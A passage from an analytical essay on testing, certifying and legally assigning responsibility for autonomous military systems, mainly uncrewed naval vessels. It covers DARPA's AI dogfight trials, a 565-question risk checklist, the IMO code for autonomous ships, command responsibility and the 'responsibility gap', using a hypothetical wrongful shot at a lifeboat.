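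The programs then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. It made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, some of them against a crewed F-16 that came within 2,000 feet. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but did not say who won. Even if all 21 flights had been free of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 13%. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of software along the way. Making corrections quickly helps development, but strictly speaking the flights did not all test the same program, and the count of failure-free flights has to restart with each change.

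In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A for about an hour and told reporters afterwards that he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons. One flight without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 95%, but Kendall also knew about the earlier tests, so he was not relying on that flight alone. People come to trust a new colleague in a similar way, and they can come to trust software like this much sooner than they should.

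A follow-on DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, extends the problem to groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. Shield AI, whose software flew the drone formations in November, bought Heron Systems in 2021.

### A checklist of 565 questions

Commanders also need a tool they can use the day before a vessel sails. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 possible risks, drawn from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. It words each risk as a question and sorts them into 13 dimensions. Some questions apply before anyone buys the system, such as whether its tests represented the complexity of the place where it will operate and whether there are records of where its data and software came from. Others concern the mission, such as whether the vessel needs to be autonomous at all, whether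 it can recognise people whom the law protects, and whether the mission will last longer or range further than the planners assumed.

A buyer can turn one of these questions into a contract requirement, so that "can the system detect that it has lost its link?" becomes "the system shall detect that it has lost its link". A commander can use the same question to assess risk before an operation. Stumborg and colleagues want the military to keep one official list of the questions and publish as much of it as possible.

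For the convoy patrol, the list would be most useful where the admiral answers "I don't know". At a minute each, 565 questions would take her more than nine hours, so her staff would have to choose the relevant ones. Because the vessel is unarmed, they might leave out the question about people in the water. If each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong, she could expect five or six wrong answers in the full list. A checklist also doesn't naturally represent risks that combine, like the failed IFF and the failed data link on the Gettysburg.

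The commander's training matters as well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires training and doctrine that let commanders understand the "capabilities, and limitations of the system's autonomy" in realistic conditions. A good test would be to ask her, before an exercise, what the vessel will do in twenty situations, and then count how often she is right. This inexpensive test would directly measure whether the vessel decides as she expects.

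### Certification before the contract, and the price of delay

ARI wants the evidence even earlier, before the Pentagon awards a contract. In April 2026 it proposed that Congress require military AI to meet standards for robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy by that point. Each system would come with a standard document stating which tests it had passed, what its training data represented, how it was known to fail and what it was suitable for. ARI argues that brittleness and opacity come from a system's design, and that operators can do little about them once it is in service.

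This would probably give buyers better information, and a list of known failures would be useful to any commander. But a certificate can cover only the product, and much of what the patrol vessel did wrong came from its orders, which nobody had written when the Navy bought it. The early date could also favour large companies that can afford to test before they have a customer. And since the software will change after the contract, the certificate needs an expiry date or a rule on substantial changes like the directive's.

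The Pentagon's objection is that testing takes too long. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", and ARI says the department has judged that going slowly is worse than going ahead with safety questions unresolved. In a war this can be true. Suppose that replacing crewed patrols with USVs would save two sailors' lives a month, and that another year of testing would reduce the chance of a mistake that kills 300 people. The delay would lead to 24 deaths, so the testing is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than 8 percentage points. In peacetime, if crewed patrols lose one sailor every five years, the same year of testing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than about 0.07 points.

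A navy can also usually introduce some uses of these vessels before others. It can send them to watch convoys while it is still testing whether they should be allowed to shoot, and logs from the patrols will improve the tests. How long the testing takes also depends partly on funding. The Senate committee wants a Pentagon office to judge these weapons, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. If that left it with a third of its testers, work that now takes four months could take a year.

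## Who answers for the decision

Testing can make a fatal mistake less likely, but a navy that sends out enough vessels for long enough will eventually have one. On a crewed warship, the captain is the first person asked to answer for it.

### What a captain answers for

US Navy regulations call a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute". She can delegate authority to her officers but still answers for what they do with it. Pyle (2019), in *The Culture of Command*, illustrates this with the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, which collided with a container ship off Japan on 17 June 2017, killing seven sailors. The captain was asleep. The officer in charge of the bridge should have kept clear of the other ship and called the captain, but did neither. The Navy removed the captain from command and charged him with crimes including negligent homicide, then dropped the charges for reasons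 unrelated to their substance. It also removed the commanders at three levels above him.

The Navy can remove a captain for a "loss of confidence" without proving a crime, and removal usually ends the captain's career. Pyle, a Navy lawyer, sees this as a useful way to enforce unwritten standards. But an officer can also lose her ship over something she could hardly have prevented.

A captain who expects to answer for a junior officer's mistakes has a strong reason to train him well, write clear standing orders and get out of bed when he calls. The same expectation can distort her judgment. In the earlier example, a wrongful shootdown counted as 3 units of harm and a missed attack as 1, so the captain should fire when the probability of an attack is above 0.75. Suppose fear for her career adds 2 units to whichever mistake she expects to be punished for. Her threshold rises to 5/6, or about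 0.83, if that mistake is shooting down an innocent aircraft, and falls to 3/6, or 0.5, if it is letting her ship be hit. After the attack on the Stark, the Navy reprimanded both Brindel and Moncrief, and their careers ended. Other captains in the Gulf must have noticed, though nobody can say how much it influenced Rogers a year later.

Software has no career to lose, so withdrawing a faulty program is closer to a repair than a punishment. A programmed penalty for harming bystanders can replace part of the captain's fear, but not her reasons for asking awkward questions before anything goes wrong. Someone who can still change the outcome must have those reasons, such as an engineer before delivery or an officer before the vessel leaves port. But an officer who must answer for everything the software does may prefer to keep the vessel in port. Pyle warns that liability can discourage commanders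 from using new technology even when it is more accurate.

### Command responsibility

International law has a narrower doctrine of command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of war crimes that her subordinates commit. In the best-known case, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death after his forces killed an estimated 35,000 civilians in the Philippines during the Second World War. Courts have since disagreed about how much a commander must have known. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires that she knew or, in the circumstances, should have known.

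Pyle considers how different standards of liability would apply to a commander who uses an autonomous machine. Under strict liability, she could be guilty even if nobody could have predicted what the machine did. Under a "should have known" standard, she would have to understand the machine and take steps to prevent it from committing a crime. A standard based on omissions would require her to monitor it and intervene, which she cannot do once the link to the machine fails.

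The doctrine also fits machines badly because it makes a commander liable for somebody else's crime, and software cannot form the intent that most war crimes require. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Pyle quotes, adds that machines are not soldiers and have no place in the relationships of authority and obedience in a chain of command. A commander who deliberately sends a USV to attack civilians is still guilty, because that crime is her own. Honest mistakes are harder, and the Fitzgerald charges suggest that criminal law handles them poorly even when only humans are involved.

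### Whether a warship needs anyone aboard

Another legal question is whether an uncrewed vessel may fight at all. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that bears marks showing its nationality. A commissioned officer must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The definition matters in peacetime because other states may not board or seize a warship. According to Baird Maritime's *Unmanned vessels*, only warships and military aircraft have belligerent rights in war, such as the right to attack or to enforce a blockade.

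On a strict reading, a vessel with nobody aboard has no crew and so cannot be a warship. *From technology to law* takes this view and argues that the crew requirement separates a warship from a weapon. A USV would then be something a warship uses, like a torpedo. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, thought it unclear whether uncrewed craft were ships and unlikely that they could be warships. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that scholars still debate whether uncrewed craft count as vessels.

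In *The Warship's Remote Operator*, Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, interpret the article by its purpose. They trace its wording to a 1907 Hague convention, whose drafters wanted warships to be under state control and military discipline. An officer and crew can provide both from a distance. The US Navy's legal handbook, last updated in 2022, also says there is "no requirement the commanding officer or crew be physically on board". *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, by SCSPI, a research group in Beijing, calls this an egregious attempt to make international law unilaterally.

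SCSPI is right that one navy's handbook cannot bind other countries. Still, the purposive reading seems better, because it assigns a state and an officer to a vessel that might otherwise have neither. The reading fits poorly when the communications link fails, since an officer who cannot reach a vessel is hardly commanding it in the ordinary sense. Cheema and Sarandinaki reply that the master of a fully autonomous vessel is whoever the state appoints, and that her degree of involvement depends on the risk. Under that approach the vessel always has a master, but the appointment does not give her control of it.

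Putting a civilian aboard for safety can make a vessel's status less clear, which could cast doubt on its right to use its weapons. Navies traditionally class ships under civilian masters as auxiliaries, which may support combat but not conduct attacks. The Navy's test vessels Ranger and Mariner reportedly carried civilian master mariners and had a button that stopped the vessel and returned it to manual control.

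RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that the classification could also determine who is to blame. If a drone is a ship, responsibility might fall on the state that registered it, and if it is a weapon, on the commanders who deployed it. In practice these responsibilities probably overlap, because a state answers for what its armed forces do with ships or weapons, and an officer can commit a crime with either.

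### The code for merchant ships

Merchant shipping now has more detailed rules. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). A trial phase will come first, and an IMO committee was due to start planning it in December 2026.

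IMO's code for autonomous ships excludes warships and naval auxiliaries. Its central rule, printed in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), is that every ship it covers should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns on one voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The ship's systems should record enough to reconstruct automated decisions and keep those records for at least 30 days. A navy would need to keep them much longer, since its uncrewed surface vessels may be away for months.

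The code leaves civil and criminal liability to other laws. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Neves da Luz worries more about a "capability gap" than a gap in responsibility. In a capability gap, a master is responsible for a duty but lacks the information, time, authority or means to carry it out. A master ashore, for instance, can help people in danger only if the ship is built for it. The code therefore calls for rescue plans and for rescue equipment that works without a crew. If it had applied to the USV shadowing the convoy, somebody would have had to plan for people in the water before the vessel sailed.

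A navy cannot adopt the rule on intervening unchanged. A merchant ship that loses contact can switch to a safe state planned in advance, such as stopping. But a warship may lose contact because an enemy is jamming it, and that is when its navy most wants it to carry on.

### A wrongful shot

Suppose a captain ashore signs the release for an armed USV to guard an anchorage in wartime. The USV may fire on enemy attack boats inside a marked area, even when it is out of contact. Her staff proposed a limit of 6 hours without contact, but she expected jamming and extended it to 48.

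On the second night, with the link jammed, a civilian lifeboat crosses the area at 25 knots to reach a burning fishing boat. The software classifies it as an attack boat and fires, killing the lifeboat's crew of five. Investigators find that the manufacturer had warned in its test report of poor results with small craft in heavy spray. The captain's staff had the report, but nobody showed it to her.

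### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns its behaviour, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. In the lifeboat case, the programmers did not intend the deaths and had disclosed the weakness. The captain neither selected the target nor knew about the weakness. The USV selected the target, but nobody can meaningfully punish it.

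This gap is smaller than it first appears because the defect was known. The staff officer who kept the report to himself was careless, and the captain could have asked for it. If the report had contained no warning and every test had gone well, there might be nobody to blame. The same is true of some accidents involving only people, such as one caused by a hidden crack in a rudder, and most of us accept that. Weapons may deserve a stricter standard because a navy chooses to use them to kill.

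Pyle thinks existing practice can cover most of the gap. Investigators can look for a careless programmer, a badly written requirement or operator misuse, as they would after any accident, and the Navy can remove an officer from command when a criminal conviction would be unjust. Removal puts a name on the record, but if the complaint is that nobody deserves blame, removing a blameless captain does not answer it.

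If the responsibility gap is real, a navy should not release a weapon unless somebody understands it well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. This requirement would give officers a strong reason to refuse systems they cannot predict, and it would rule out some learning systems altogether.

### The chain from designer to release

Cheema and Sarandinaki deny that there is a gap. They argue that a ship does not kill by itself, because people decided to build it for some purpose, set its operating limits and launched it. In the lifeboat case, these people include the engineers who trained the classifier, the officials who accepted it, the staff officer with the report and the captain.

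This describes the events better than saying that the machine did it, but it does not divide the blame. Everyone in the chain can blame someone else. The engineers disclosed the problem, the officials relied on the captain to set sensible limits, and the captain relied on her staff. Cheema and Sarandinaki conclude that the remote operator is responsible, however weak her control. That seems hard on an operator who inherited a bad release and then lost the link.

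The chain is useful only if investigators can reconstruct it. They would need to know which version of the software was aboard, who chose its firing threshold, who saw the test results and who changed 6 hours to 48. The merchant code would help by requiring that software be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it.

### The officer who sets the weapons posture

*Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, argues that the armed forces have already settled who answers for a decision to fire when the crew is human. Commanders set one of three weapons control statuses. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. The commander who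 sets the status for an autonomous weapon would be responsible for the results, as she is with a human crew. Navies would allow the looser settings only where targets are easy to tell apart.

Holding the captain responsible for the posture she set gives the clearest answer in the lifeboat case, which is that she answers for the deaths. Officers also already know the vocabulary. But she had in effect ordered "weapons tight", and the software fired because the lifeboat passed its test for a positive identification. With a human gunner, she would have a fair idea of what he counted as positive. Here an engineer chose the threshold, perhaps 0.9 or 0.99, and the captain may never have seen it. She can fairly be held responsible for the posture only if she knows how the software applies it.

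The article also seems to overstate how easy it is to tell targets apart in some places. It calls the problem "nearly trivial" in a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, because few civilian ships would be there. But the Gettysburg shot down an American jet when there was no civilian traffic to cause confusion, and lifeboats go wherever people are in trouble, including in war zones. In practice, this view requires a named officer for every release, a written status, and training in how each program interprets that status.

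### Judgment across the whole engagement

In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework* (January 2026), Deveraux argues that the debate focuses too much on the moment of firing. People exercise judgment long before a weapon selects a target, when they design it, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment, and Deveraux wants policy to state what a commander must do before launch to meet that standard.

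He would start by training and certifying the people who plan for and operate these weapons, partly through simulated missions in complicated situations. The level of command that can authorise a release would depend on the weapon. A division or joint task force might control the most controversial ones, while battalions could release others. Planners would work through a checklist covering the area, the permitted targets, how long the weapon may operate without human contact and the reasons for using an autonomous weapon. Units would investigate every unexpected result, and mishaps would be recorded in a shared database like the one the Pentagon already keeps for aviation.

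This approach works best for the lifeboat case, because most of what went wrong happened before the shot. A certified captain would have been more likely to ask for the test report, and the checklist would have made her justify the 48 hours. Suppose an innocent fast boat crosses the area every 12 hours on average, and the software mistakes one in 200 for an attacker. The chance of a wrongful attack is then about 0.25% in 6 hours and 2% in 48, so her change from 6 hours to 48 made one about eight times as likely. An earlier weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, searched an area for vehicles to destroy. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary quoted by Deveraux, says it never entered service because Pentagon leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search grew longer or wider.

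The weakest part of the proposal is that, under the policy, planning by a trained and certified staff would satisfy the requirement for human judgment. A staff could complete the checklist and still send out a vessel with a known flaw, and the paperwork would then protect them from blame. The checklist seems more useful as evidence of what the captain knew than as proof that she judged well.

Deveraux also argues that a mistaken attack need not end anyone's career. That conflicts with the Navy's custom, but it would probably produce more honest reports, since people admit errors more readily when it is safe to do so. A navy could reserve dismissal for officers who ignored or hid a warning.

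### The right to refuse

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software. His legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise him. He has no procedure, so he invents one. The strike goes well, and he thinks about it for six months. According to the article, Australia has not yet published a standard for such decisions.

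The article proposes that the commander repeat back the software's version, its confidence and the source of its data. A second officer would have to approve the riskier strikes. The legal adviser would ask five set questions, the last being what the commander would ask if there were ten more seconds. The article ends by reminding officers that they can say no.

Because a USV may lose contact, the captain has to make any refusal before it leaves, when she has hours or days to think instead of seconds. She could ask her staff what the vessel would do if a lifeboat crossed the area, and decline to sign off on the mission if nobody knew. If the admiral sent it out anyway, the record should show her objection. Pyle suggests that a commander may bear less responsibility when a superior orders her to use a system she advised against.

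Written permission to refuse may not be enough. Tryon's officers had written permission to depart from a dangerous order, and Markham still rammed the flagship. A navy could check whether the right to refuse is real by counting how often officers use it. If they have signed 300 releases and declined none, the vessels may be excellent, or the officers may not believe that refusing is safe.
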